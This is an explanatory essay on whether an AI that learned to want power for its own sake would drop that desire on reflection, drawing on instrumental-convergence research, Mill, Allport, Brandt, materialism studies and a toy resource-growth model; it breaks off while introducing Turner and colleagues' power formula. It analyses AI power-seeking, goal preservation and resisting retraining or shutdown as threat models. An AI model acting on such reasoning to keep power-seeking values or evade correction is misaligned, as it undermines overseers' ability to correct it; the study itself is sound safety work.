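# Would an agent that came to want power for its own sake drop that desire on reflection?

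## The argument that a learned desire for power survives reflection

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person or an AI system. An agent that wants something only as a means to something else can come to want it for its own sake. For example, a person who has spent years earning money to buy things may come to want money itself. Writers on AI safety worry that training could similarly lead an AI system to want power for its own sake. According to a further argument, such a desire would be harder to lose than most acquired desires, and an agent that reviewed its values and discarded those it was better off without would tend to keep it.

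### Means, ends and power

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) explains the underlying distinction between *terminal value*, which a thing has when someone wants it for its own sake, and *instrumental value*, which it has when they want it only because it helps to get something else. In his example, someone who wants chocolate pockets their car keys to drive to the supermarket, then hears that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate. They take the keys back out of their pocket, because the keys had only instrumental value as a way to get the chocolate, which they wanted for its own sake.

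Yudkowsky also put this in the notation of decision theory, where an agent picks the action $A$ with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(A)=\sum_{O} U(O)\,P(O\mid A)$$

Here $U(O)$ is how much the agent wants outcome $O$, and $P(O\mid A)$ is the probability that action $A$ leads to it. Terminal values are terms in $U$, while instrumental values come from $P$, the agent's beliefs about what leads to what, and change whenever those beliefs change. A value is *terminalized* when it began as instrumental but now has its own term in $U$. Someone with a terminalized love of car keys would still want the keys after hearing the news about the chocolate.

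Whether a goal is terminal or instrumental depends on the agent that holds it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that a hedonist's final end may be happiness, while a deontologist's is acting in accordance with a moral law. So whether power is a terminal goal depends on what the particular agent wants.

*Power* means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including through resources, influence and open options. This is close to the field's ordinary usage. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes power-seeking as an umbrella term for gaining and keeping influence over one's environment, which includes preserving options. Power is the standard example of a *convergent value*, something useful as a means to most goals. Knowledge, resources and survival are others. *Institutional AI* (2026) repeats the well-known example of an agent that wants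 only to calculate digits of π. Even this agent would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources, since more resources would let it calculate more digits.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form. He argued that several values would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a critical discussion, separates the prediction that agents will pursue these values from the claim that the values would be useful to them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise treats it as an empirical question whether a learned system recognizes an incentive to pursue them and acts on it.

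None of this requires an agent to value power for its own sake, because seeking power can be the best policy for achieving some other goal, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also observes. An agent that wants digits of π and an agent that wants power for its own sake may therefore behave alike for a long time. Their behavior would differ once more power was no longer worth the effort for calculating π, because the first agent would then stop gathering machines and get on with the calculation.

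### How training could make power an end

Reinforcement learning runs an AI system through many attempts at a task, scores each attempt, and adjusts the system to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually depends only on what the system did, not on why. Suppose that gathering resources early helps with most tasks. A system that works out each time that resources will help, and then gathers them, scores well. A system that is simply drawn to resources also scores well, so training could produce either one. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls the change from means to end "intrinsification" and traces the human version to the brain's reward signal. Buying something one wants triggers the signal, and because money is repeatedly present when this happens, money eventually triggers it alone. The paper considers the same change feasible in AI agents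 if they keep adapting after training.

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes a small experiment that illustrates this ambiguity. A tiny neural network learned to find cheese in virtual mazes, and during training the cheese was always somewhere in the top right. When the experimenters put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it and headed for the top-right corner. Going there had been a good way to reach the cheese, and the network had learned to do it even when the cheese was somewhere else. The network was not seeking power, and its rudimentary goal is weak evidence of what a system able to examine its own values would want. But the experiment shows that good performance in training can leave open which goal produced it.

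An *accidental value* is a terminal value that nobody intended and that the learning process happened to produce. The pull towards the corner is an accidental value, or a rudimentary version of one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) is about a related problem: a system that learns its goals by watching people's choices can mistake their means for their ends.

### Three standards for judging one's own values

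In *reflection*, an agent examines its own values and can keep, change or drop them. Dropping a value this way is *reflective removal*. Whether a desire for power would survive reflection depends heavily on the standard the agent judges it by, and there are at least three candidates.

An agent might judge its desire for power by all its present values, including that desire, which then counts as a reason to keep it. This is the reasoning behind *goal-content integrity*, the tendency of an agent to keep its present final goals from being changed. *Problems with Robin Hanson's Quillette Article On AI* (2023), a forum post, gives it as the standard view that an AI with control over its own values will keep them and resist attempts to modify them. If that is right, a desire for power would survive reflection, but so would any other desire, such as a fondness for top-right corners.

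Or the agent might set the value under review aside and consult only the others. What matters then is the *removal gain*, how much better the agent's other values would be served if it dropped this one. Write $U_{-k}$ for the agent's utility with value $k$ left out, $\pi$ for the way the agent behaves while it holds $k$, and $\pi_{-k}$ for the way it would behave without $k$. Then

$$G_k = E[U_{-k}\mid \pi_{-k}] - E[U_{-k}\mid \pi]$$

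For a flawless planner, the removal gain is never negative, because $\pi_{-k}$ is by definition the best way of serving $U_{-k}$ (assuming that nobody treats the agent differently for having changed). Every accidental value would then be at least slightly worth dropping if doing so took no effort and carried no risk. But changing one's own values probably takes effort and may go wrong, so an agent has reason to drop only those values whose removal gain outweighs the effort and risk. The argument about power works best by this standard.

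An agent might also care about its values as a whole, and prefer them to be simple and coherent. Reflection of this kind can lead to *value systematization*, in which the agent replaces several values with one simpler, broader value that covers them. In *ricraz's shortform*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gives the example of ordinary moral concerns, such as caring about other people's welfare, which can develop into a thoroughgoing utilitarianism. A preference for simplicity could either weaken or strengthen a desire for power. An agent that already seeks power as a means to everything else gains nothing by also wanting it for its own sake, and might drop that desire as redundant. But power is broad enough to cover narrower desires for money, status or influence, and an agent that systematized those desires could end up wanting power more than before.

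### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Training can terminalize power.
2. Reflection mainly removes values that obstruct an agent's other values.
3. A desire for power seldom obstructs other values, because power serves nearly all of them.
4. Power equips its holder to resist change.

Therefore a terminalized desire for power will tend to outlast a typical accidental value.

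The conclusion is only that an agent with a learned desire for power would usually keep it longer than its stranger accidental desires. The agent might still drop the desire for power eventually, and the conclusion doesn't imply that most agents will acquire it.

No canonical paper sets out this argument. Its premise about training comes from work on how learned goals drift away from intended ones, its premise about obstruction from the literature on convergent values, and its premise about resistance from the case for goal-content integrity. The closest thing to an early statement of the whole argument is in the comments under the post about Hanson's article, where in August 2023 a blogger called Thoth Hermes disputed the standard view that an AI's final goals are fixed. The commenter proposed that terminal values are "the ones most unlikely to be changed", since an agent can keep them while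 its less settled goals change. On this account, power, resources and self-preservation, which most writers call instrumental, would have the better claim to be called terminal. An agent would have reasons to keep them because they are "more broadly and generally useful".

Another commenter objected that a low chance of conflict with other values is not what makes a value terminal. The objection is right about what "terminal" means, and Thoth Hermes said that the property was not meant as a full definition. The prediction about which values last could still be true if "terminal" keeps its usual meaning.

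A thought experiment in the same thread is about whether final goals can change. An AI that wants green paperclips meets a stronger one that wants blue paperclips, and the stronger one proposes that the green AI rewrite itself to want blue so that they can avoid a fight. Thoth Hermes thought the green AI might accept if it cared more about having goals it could satisfy than about green. The reply was that an AI willing to accept had never wanted green for its own sake. But this makes it true by definition that terminal values never change, and people do stop wanting things they once wanted for their own sake. If "terminal" only means "wanted for its own sake", an agent could still drop a terminal value on reflection, and the comparison between values is worth making.

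### How likely is the desire in the first place?

Forecasters have considered whether training can make an AI want power for its own sake. *AI Goals Forecast*, published in April 2025 as a companion to AI 2027, a fictional scenario of rapid AI progress, examines what goals the scenario's fully automated research engineer, Agent-3, would have. Kokotajlo considers several hypotheses, including that Agent-3 would adopt its written specification, its developers' intentions, or the pursuit of reward itself. Another is that it would adopt "proxies and/or instrumentally convergent goals", and the document states explicitly that the convergent goals would be valued for their own sake. Because accumulating resources and learning important things are often useful, an AI might develop a drive to accumulate resources or a curiosity drive. Something similar seems to have happened to people, who come to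 care about reputation or career success because pursuing these things went together with reward.

Three of the scenario's authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, estimated the probability that each kind of goal would feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour. They gave 50%, 80% and 50% for proxies and convergent goals, and 15%, 30% and 40% for the goals the developers intended. The figures can add up to more than 100% because several kinds of goal can feature at once. The scenario's authors describe themselves as extremely uncertain.

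These numbers are upper limits for a desire for power, and possibly loose ones, because the row also covers every other proxy, meaning any goal that matched reward in training but differs from it elsewhere, such as reaching the top-right corner. Even within the convergent goals, a desire for power or resources is only one possibility, alongside curiosity and an aversion to repetition. Kokotajlo himself notes that convergent goals are rather specific compared with all the other proxies, which counts against them. Against the whole category, he notes that the intended goals would also have earned high reward, so training might have settled on those instead. The forecast supports the claim that informed people take the first premise seriously as a possibility, but it gives no separate estimate for a desire for power.

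### Useful to have, or worth wanting?

If an agent did come to want power for its own sake, the desire might survive reflection because power is also useful for the agent's other goals. Kokotajlo gives an example of a less useful desire. An AI spends its early training on thousands of computer games and comes to want score numbers to go up. Later it does office work, and someone adds a shiny score counter to its messaging program. The AI is now distracted from its work by wanting to make the counter rise. If it reviewed its values with the work in mind, it would find that this desire hinders the work and does nothing to help it. A desire to accumulate resources would at least leave it better supplied for the work.

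However, usefulness is a reason to have power, and an agent can see that reason without wanting power for its own sake. If it dropped the desire, it would still seek power wherever power helped, just as the π-calculator does. The usefulness of power therefore gives the agent little reason to keep the desire, but it does weaken the reason to drop it, because the agent would have done most of what the desire makes it do anyway. The agent gains from dropping the desire only by avoiding the excess, such as gathering resources past the point where they are worth the effort, or holding on to influence when using it would serve another goal.

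The size of that excess varies with the agent and its circumstances. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that any comparison between actions must include the downsides of both, and acquiring power can have large downsides. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a general version of the convergence thesis but argues that such results predict behaviour better to the extent that agents have opportunities for absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with limited aims may soon have all the power it can use, and any more would be wasted. A *bounded agent*, one with limited computation, foresight or accuracy, may misjudge how much power it can use. If training has made an agent *corrigible*, meaning disposed to accept and not obstruct correction or shutdown by its overseers, it has at least one value that a desire for power could directly interfere with.

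The premise about resistance to change should distinguish changes that other people make to an agent from changes the agent makes to itself. Power helps an agent fend off other people's attempts to retrain it or shut it down. It doesn't stop the agent from dropping a desire on reflection, and a powerful agent may even have better tools for rewriting its own values. Power also protects everything its holder wants, not only the desire for power. If the AI with the score-counter habit became powerful enough to prevent retraining, the habit would be as safe from its developers as the desire for power was.

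So the fourth premise gives little reason to expect a desire for power to outlast the same agent's other accidental values. It matters more when comparing agents. If two systems are alike except that one wants power for its own sake, that one will probably acquire somewhat more power, and its developers will then find it somewhat harder to correct. After many rounds of attempted correction, a disproportionate number of the systems that still had their accidental values would want power, even if none of them had ever reflected on whether to keep wanting it.

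## People who come to want money and power for their own sake

John Stuart Mill believed that happiness is the only thing anyone ultimately wants, so in *Utilitarianism* (1863) he had to explain why some people want money for its own sake. He argued that money begins as a means to happiness and becomes a part of it. At first, money is no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles" and is worth only what it will buy. But someone who keeps using it to satisfy other desires comes to associate it with them, and may end up wanting to own it more than to spend it. Mill added that this desire can keep growing while the desires that money once served fade. That is a good sign that it has become terminal, since a purely instrumental desire, like the one for Yudkowsky's car keys, would have faded with them.

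Mill thought power and fame differ a little from money because they also bring some immediate pleasure that at least seems natural. He still thought their strongest attraction was "the immense aid they give to the attainment of our other wishes". Since power helps with nearly everything a person wants, the person comes to associate it with all of those things, and in some characters the desire for it grows stronger than every other. This is a psychological reason to expect convergent values in particular to become terminal, because a means to many ends picks up more associations than a means to one. But it only explains how the desire arises and why it is strong. Mill did list permanence among the advantages of acquired pleasures over primitive ones, but he meant acquired pleasures generally, including the love of virtue, and he didn't ask what would happen to the love of power on reflection.

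Mill thought virtue becomes an end in the same way, since people first want it because it leads to pleasure or protects them from pain. But he thought the love of virtue makes someone a blessing to the people around them, while the love of money, power or fame often makes them harmful. He therefore approved of the love of power only up to the point where it did more harm than good to the general happiness. Mill was judging by everyone's happiness, so a lover of power who reflected on their own values would reach the same judgement only if they cared about the people they were harming. If they did care, their desire for power would obstruct one of their own values.

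### Motives that outlive their original purpose

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then become independent of them. He was writing against psychoanalysts and instinct theorists, who held that every adult interest came from a few basic drives and still got its energy from them. Allport thought the connection was only historical, just as a tree grows from a seed that no longer nourishes it.

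Many of Allport's examples come from everyday life. A sailor first goes to sea to earn a living, and years later, as a wealthy banker, still craves the sea. A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job even when careful work costs him money. A miser who learned thrift in hard times goes on hoarding after they have passed. A businessman who has long been financially secure works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, for the sake of his plans. Allport also drew on animal experiments. Rats that had learned a habit because they were hungry often performed it when they were full, and rats trained on a long path to a goal kept using it for a time after they had learned a shorter one.

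Behaviourists objected that the old reward might still be at work through some hidden association. For example, an angler who has always gone fishing on balmy days may feel like fishing whenever his thermometer at home shows similar weather, but it would be wrong to conclude that his desire now sustains itself. Allport replied that this explanation makes people's interests depend on chance stimuli, whereas people with a strong interest pick out the things that feed it.

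The reply is fairly convincing for the sailor, who no longer needs the sea to make a living. It is less convincing for money. The miser could still exchange his hoard for safety or respect, so his hoarding may never have lost its original reward. If money's usefulness helps the desire for it last, it also makes it hard to tell whether the person wants money for its own sake. The businessman who works himself back into poverty is a better example, because his plans now destroy the security they once brought, but Allport offers him as a familiar type, not a documented case.

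The psychologist William McDougall also objected that if means can turn into motives, well-practised skills such as walking should become stronger and stronger motives. Allport partly agreed. He wrote that a motive subsides when its goal is reached or the skill becomes automatic, and that the interests that last are those nobody ever completes, such as learning or a craft. Money and power seem to belong with these, since a fortune can always be larger. By contrast, the network that headed for the top-right corner of its maze could get there. So a desire for power might last partly because it has no finishing point, a reason unrelated to power's usefulness. A passion for collecting bric-a-brac could last for the same reason.

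Allport's account also covers harmful motives, such as phobias and compulsions. He cites W. E. Leonard, who traced an intense phobia to a childhood fright from a locomotive and was no less afraid afterwards. Allport thought insight ought to remove such motives but too often fails to. A person can know that a phobia obstructs most of what they want to do and still have it. So an acquired human motive doesn't have to be useful to survive reflection, and the fact that misers stay miserly is weak evidence that their love of money has lasted because it is useful.

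### Brandt's test

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for whether a desire can withstand the facts. Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* explains that Brandt applied it to intrinsic desires, or terminal values, which a person would still have after putting all thought of consequences out of mind. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Nobody may influence the result with prestige, value-laden language, rewards or punishments, because Brandt wanted only facts and logic to affect it. He called the procedure "cognitive psychotherapy", and counted a desire as irrational if it would not survive the procedure and rational otherwise. Hubin's *Irrational Desires* (1991) gives the example of someone who wants children. Their desire would be irrational if it faded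 under repeated, vivid thoughts of dirty diapers and sleepless nights.

Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, goes through four sources of desires that might fail:

- A false belief. Someone wants to be a stockbroker to satisfy their parents' wish for them to be secure for life, then learns that the parents care more about their happiness.
- Advertising or cultural bias. Someone looks down on a low-prestige job that they might enjoy.
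- Untypical examples. After one bite, someone assumes that all dogs are apt to bite.
- Severe early deprivation. A childhood of powerlessness may leave a drive to accumulate power, and a childhood of poverty a drive to accumulate wealth.

The facts are meant to work by breaking mistaken associations. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of the same book, Piper imagines an adult who as an infant came to associate condensed milk with being cared for, and who now craves it to the exclusion of friendship. Repeatedly noticing that milk and care are different should weaken the craving.

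Brandt's commentators don't report how a desire for money or power that has become an end in itself would do on this test, so what follows is an inference. The stockbroker's desire should fade once they learn what their parents want, and the craving for milk should fade because milk was never a source of friendship. But if the method works by breaking mistaken associations, it has fewer to break in a love of money, because money usually does help people get what they want. Someone who pictures this vividly may associate money with getting what they want even more firmly. The same holds for power.

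But the relevant facts also include how much the person already has. A miser could remind himself each evening that he will never spend what he saved that day, however useful money is in general. If he were vividly enough aware of this, his desire for more might weaken. That depends on whether the desire responds to what more money could do for him or to a lifetime of associations with money itself. A desire that came from deprivation may be even harder to get rid of. Piper doubts that remembering an impoverished childhood would extinguish the desire for a wealthy lifestyle, and suggests that it might strengthen the desire by giving the person a reason for self-congratulation.

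Even if a desire for power survived reflection, that would be only a weak endorsement of it. Brandt accepted that some desires may resist extinction simply because people learned them so firmly at an early age, and he counted these as rational. Sennett objects that a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger would then have a rational desire to keep eating. A desire can therefore survive reflection either because the facts support it or because they have no effect on it. The argument about power requires that the facts support the desire, but a person who still loves power after reflection could be an example of either.

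Failing the test can be equally uninformative. Hubin points out that a desire to spend one's life with someone might not survive knowledge of every thought that person has ever had, and a taste for tripe might not survive vivid thoughts of where it comes from. The desire would then be lost to insecurity or squeamishness, and neither makes it irrational. Brandt himself saw that a broad version of the test would rule out almost everything people learn to like. In a passage that Piper quotes, his examples include Christmas carols and affection for one's mother. Comparing how easily different desires fade would avoid this problem and is closer to what the argument about power claims.

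Hubin prefers a standard in the tradition of David Hume, under which a person has reason to get rid of a desire when it interferes with satisfying their desires overall. This is close to judging a desire by its removal gain. He imagines someone so used to getting a cool drink from a faucet that she now wants to turn on faucets for its own sake. Brandt's test depends on whether the facts would extinguish this desire, while the Humean standard depends on how much the habit interferes with satisfying her desires overall, which is probably very little.

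### How stable these desires are in practice

The closest evidence on whether people lose such desires comes from research on materialism, which psychologists measure by asking how important money and possessions are to someone. In *Changes in materialism, changes in psychological well-being* (2013), Kasser, Rosenblum and colleagues followed three groups over time and ran an experiment with a fourth. Stability here is the correlation between people's first and last scores. It would be 1 if people's scores kept the same order and relative spacing, and about 0 if early scores didn't help predict later ones.

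| Participants | Interval | Stability of materialism |
|---|---|---|
| 118 Americans, from age 18 to 30 | 12 years | .43 |
| 147 US college graduates | 2 years | .80 |
| 515 Icelanders after the 2008 banking collapse | 6 months | .67 |
| 71 US adolescents, half of them in an intervention | about 12 months | .66 |

Materialism is fairly durable, then, but over twelve years many people's levels of it change a lot relative to their peers'. On average, the American participants gave financial success less relative importance at 30 than at 18, although the questionnaires at the two ages differed. The Icelanders became slightly more materialistic in the six months after February 2009 (by 0.23 standard deviations). If people care more about money when it is scarce, their desire for it is probably at least partly instrumental.

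The questionnaires can't show how much of people's desire for money is for its own sake. They included items such as "I will have many expensive possessions" and "You will have a job that pays well", which people could endorse because they want what money buys. Mill's lover of money, who would rather own it than use it, might even score lower than someone who wants money to buy things.

In all three groups, people who became relatively more materialistic also tended to become less happy or less mentally healthy. The standardized coefficients were modest, at .21 for mental health problems among the young Americans, and −.22 and −.30 for well-being among the graduates and the Icelanders. Kasser and colleagues also found signs that changes in well-being lead to changes in materialism, so it is unclear which causes the other. But the pattern complicates the inference from Brandt's test. Mill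 wrote that a person who loves money "is made, or thinks he would be made, happy by its mere possession". If some lovers of money are wrong to think it would make them happy, part of their desire rests on a false belief, and not all the facts about money would support that desire.

The experiment tried to reduce materialism. The researchers randomly assigned adolescents aged 10 to 17, each with a parent, to either three three-hour sessions about a month apart or no treatment. The sessions covered the difference between needs and wants and the influence of advertising. For homework, the families tracked their spending and kept a diary of the advertisements they came across. Ten months after the sessions ended, materialism had fallen slightly among the 36 adolescents who attended and risen slightly among the 35 who didn't (slopes of −0.05 and +0.05 on a standardized scale). The difference was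 statistically significant, but not after the researchers controlled for age (p = .12). Among adolescents who began with high materialism, self-esteem rose in the treated group and fell in the untreated group. The sessions had no significant effect on life satisfaction or anxiety.

Keeping a diary of advertisements reasonably approximates confronting a desire with facts about its origins. But an instructor who openly criticized materialism led the sessions, with parents in the room, and Brandt would have excluded this sort of influence. The untreated families also got hardly any attention from the researchers, so attention alone could explain some of the result.

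Parker, Kasser and colleagues (2020), in *Goals for Good*, studied adults aged 18 to 30 in the UK, Italy and Hungary, and gave the control group its own activities to control for the effect of attention. Over three sessions, the treated group set goals that were worthwhile in themselves and reflected on values that concern other people's welfare. Their materialistic goals weakened, and the change was still present two months later, but their materialistic values did not change significantly. Redirecting what these people pursued seems to have been easier than changing how much they thought money mattered. The sessions strengthened rival aims and didn't ask people to examine their love of money, so even the change in goals is poor evidence about Brandt's kind of reflection.

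### Power as a value among others

Studies that directly measure how much people value power give the argument less support. Psychologists commonly use Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which arranges ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* says that one of the scheme's two main dimensions contrasts power and achievement with benevolence and universalism, which are roughly care for those close to us and care for everyone else. *Materialism and Living Well* (2018) reports a similar conflict between materialism and the values of personal growth, close relationships and helping others. Power is useful to someone who wants to help others, but people who value power highly tend to value helping others less. It is therefore doubtful that a desire for power seldom obstructs people's other values.

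Conflict between values seems to come before change. In *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change*, Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024) combined 13 samples totaling 7,126 children and adolescents. They measured how far each participant's priorities departed from the circular pattern, for example by giving similar importance to values that normally conflict. Participants with less coherent priorities later changed them more. That fits the premise that reflection removes values which obstruct one another, although children who fill in questionnaires carelessly would also look incoherent at first and changeable later. The finding also doesn't establish which of the conflicting values weakens, since a child who cares a great deal about both power and kindness could resolve the conflict by becoming less kind.

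Adults' values are generally stable, but power may be an exception. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* cites a two-year study of Australian adults by Bardi and colleagues in which power was the least stable value, with a correlation of .26, and self-direction the most stable, at .58. *Stability and change of basic personal values* (2025) found correlations of .30 to .56 among adolescents over three years, all higher than the adults' figure for power. Taken at face value, this is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument.

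The average may hide a minority whose desire for power is stable, though. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, followed 2,875 Australian adults for two years and found that values tended to be more stable the more important they were to the person. Power could therefore be a stable value for the people who care about it most, even if it is unstable for those who care little about it. Such studies are also likely to lose the people who care most about power. The participants who left Lake's study had scored higher on power than those who stayed, and the Icelanders who dropped out of Kasser's had been more materialistic. There is little other data to check this against. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only a handful of studies that follow adults' values over time,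 most of them for three years or less.

### Where people are a poor model

People can lose interest in money or power without reflecting on it. Some tire of what they have gained, and others find that their children or their health now matter more. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* reports that older Europeans give less importance than younger ones to self-enhancement, the group of values that includes power, although surveys at a single time can't separate the effect of age from that of generation. It also repeats Schwartz's list of what might change an adult's values, which covers events in society such as war or economic crisis, physical decline, and events in a person's life such as marriage or retirement, but not reflection. An artificial agent need not age or grow bored, so it might lack whatever weakens people's desire for power.

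As Mill observed, the pursuit of power often harms other people, so they have good reason to resist anyone who pursues it openly. Someone reflecting on their own ambition has to consider the friends and allies they may lose because of it. Kasser and colleagues followed a group of graduates and found that those who came to care relatively more about money felt less autonomous, less competent and less close to others, which statistically accounted for all of the associated fall in well-being. An agent that didn't need anyone's company or goodwill would avoid much of this loss, so it would have less reason to drop its desire for power.

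People also can't delete a desire they have decided against. Mill thought the only way to strengthen a weak will to be virtuous was to get the person to associate virtue with pleasure or its absence with pain. He also thought people may go on acting from habit against their deliberate preference. A man could conclude at fifty that he would be better off without his love of money and still have it at eighty. To anyone watching, he would look just like a man who had thought it over and decided to keep it. If an agent could rewrite its own values but kept a desire for power, the reason would not be that it was unable to drop the desire.

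## An agent that builds up resources: which acquired values get in the way

People who decide against a desire usually still have it afterwards, so we can't learn from them which desires an agent would drop if it could delete them. A small model can show which desires the agent would gain most from deleting. The model is an original illustration, not a published result. Its agent plans perfectly and can drop any of its values with a fixed amount of effort and risk.

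### What an agent gains by dropping a value

Let $U_i(\pi)$ be how well a policy $\pi$ (a complete plan of action) satisfies value $i$, and let $w_i$ be the weight the agent gives to that value. The agent follows the policy $\pi^*$ that maximizes the weighted sum of all its values. With value $k$ left out, its utility is

$$U_{-k}(\pi)=\sum_{i\neq k} w_i\,U_i(\pi)$$

If $\pi_{-k}$ is the policy that maximizes this smaller sum, the removal gain of value $k$ becomes

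$$G_k = U_{-k}(\pi_{-k}) - U_{-k}(\pi^*)$$

As before, $G_k \ge 0$ for a perfect planner, because the agent could still follow $\pi^*$ after dropping value $k$.

The removal gain also has an upper limit. With value $k$ included, $\pi^*$ does at least as well as $\pi_{-k}$, and rearranging that inequality gives

$$G_k \le w_k\,[\,U_k(\pi^*) - U_k(\pi_{-k})\,]$$

The bracket is how much more fully value $k$ is satisfied because the agent holds it. For a terminal desire for power, it is the extra power the agent gets because it wants power for its own sake. If the agent would have sought almost as much power anyway, it gains little by dropping the desire. This makes precise the claim that a desire for power rarely interferes with other values.

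The lower limit helps the argument less. Since $G_k$ can't fall below zero, the agent's other values never give it a reason to keep a terminal desire for power. If the agent loses $c$ by dropping a value, it will keep a desire for power with a removal gain below $c$, but only because the gain doesn't make up for the loss.

The closest published precedent, Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), illustrates how little a terminal desire for power adds. It describes an agent that acts in several regions of a universe and maximizes the sum of its utilities across them. The agent's actions in a region can use up or produce resources. More resources only widen its choice of actions, so in this model "they are never detrimental", and the agent takes whatever resources it can use unless it has a specific incentive not to.

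Their simplest example is a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit to get a unit of energy, and spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, weighted by how much it cares about each region. If it cares nothing about a region, it burns all the bits there, or all but one, as long as there are enough 0s elsewhere to spend the energy on. The agent collects nearly all the energy it can get without valuing energy for its own sake, so adding that desire would hardly change how it treats the region.

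The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the results depend on the weights, which the model takes as given. If designers gave a high weight to the region where people live, the agent would move resources into it from elsewhere. A value's removal gain also depends on its own weight and on what else the agent cares about, so "the desire for power" has no single removal gain.

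### Ten doublings

Suppose an agent starts with one unit of resources and can double what it has in each of ten periods. Its main values don't require any spending until the growth is over. If it reinvests everything, it ends up with $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ units.

Now suppose that training left the agent with a quirk. After each doubling, it spends 5% of its resources on painting things green. Its resources then grow by a factor of 1.9 per period instead of 2, and after ten periods it has $1.9^{10}$, or about 613 units. The quirk leaves 411 fewer units for the agent's other values, a loss of 40%. Only about 68 units were spent on paint, and the rest is lost growth. For example, the tenth of a unit spent on paint in the first period would have grown to about 51 units by the end.

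If training had instead left the agent with a terminal desire for resources, it would reinvest everything, which is also the best policy for its other values, so $U_k(\pi^*)$ and $U_k(\pi_{-k})$ are equal and the removal gain is zero. The table compares these two accidental values with some others, with the removal gain measured in units of resources available to the agent's other values when growth ends.

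| Accidental value | Resources after ten periods | Removal gain during growth |
|---|---|---|
| Desire for resources | 1,024 | 0 |
| Spending 0.1% per period on green paint | 1,014 | 10 |
| Spending 5% per period on green paint | 613 | 411 |
| Refusal to hold more than 100 units | 100 | 924 |

An agent that reflected by looking for present conflicts among its values would notice in the first period that the paint uses resources that could serve its other values. It would find no such conflict with its desire for resources, so it would drop the 5% quirk first. Dropping the quirk at the start would save 411 units, compared with only 179 after five periods and 32 after nine.

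The argument about power predicts this result. But the quirk leaves the agent with fewer resources because it makes the agent spend early, not because green paint conflicts with power. An agent that wanted a lot of things to be green eventually would also reinvest everything, because it could paint far more after ten doublings. It could buy the same 68 units of paint at the end and still have 956 units for everything else. Its love of green would cause no conflict until then, so an agent that looked only for present conflicts would leave it alone. This follows from the idea that power is a convergent value. If power is useful for most goals, then an agent with almost any strange but patient goal will spend the period of growth acquiring power.

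The example separates values that call for spending now from values that can wait. The argument might still hold for typical accidental values if most of them call for spending now. The two rudimentary examples from earlier, a pull towards the top-right corner of a maze and an urge to make a score counter rise, are responses to whatever is in front of the agent, and training that rewards behaviour in particular situations may tend to produce values of this kind. But nobody has surveyed the accidental values of AI systems to check. Many could also use few resources. A quirk that takes 0.1% per period has a removal gain of only 10 units, and a preference for green machines over equally good grey ones takes nothing. Neither would be much easier to lose than a desire for power.

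The last row of the table shows an aversion to power, which the agent would have a much stronger reason to drop. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* suggests that someone who knows nothing about an agent's basic preferences should think it as likely to be averse to seeking power as attracted to it. Reflection could upset this balance, because an agent that refused to hold more than 100 units would miss most of the growth, and its other values would gain 924 units if it dropped the refusal. So reflection could make agents more power-seeking on average by removing aversions to power, even if it did nothing to protect a desire for power.

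However, a large removal gain doesn't necessarily mean that an agent should regard a value as a mistake. Suppose an agent with no quirks cares equally about curing diseases and preserving forests, and divides its 1,024 units between them. Dropping its concern for forests would free another 512 units for curing diseases, so that concern has a larger removal gain than the 5% quirk. A commitment to honesty could have an even larger one if lying were profitable. An agent that judged its values only by their removal gains might therefore discard some of the things it cares about most. Presumably an agent would consider a value's removal gain only if it already saw the value as a candidate for removal, perhaps because it had no attachment to the value beyond the urge itself. The comparison between power and green paint applies only to values that an agent already sees this way. An agent that wholeheartedly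 identified with its love of power might never calculate what it could gain by dropping it.

### Does power serve most goals?

The zero in the table depends on the assumption that more resources benefit every one of the agent's other values. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known formal evidence that something like this is generally true. The paper uses *Markov decision processes*, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions. A *reward function* $R$ represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count, and values near 1 describe a patient agent. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$.

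Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state as its average optimal value over many possible goals, with two adjustments:

$$\text{POWER}_{D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;E_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $D$ is a probability distribution over reward functions. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state because the agent can't change which state it is already in. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

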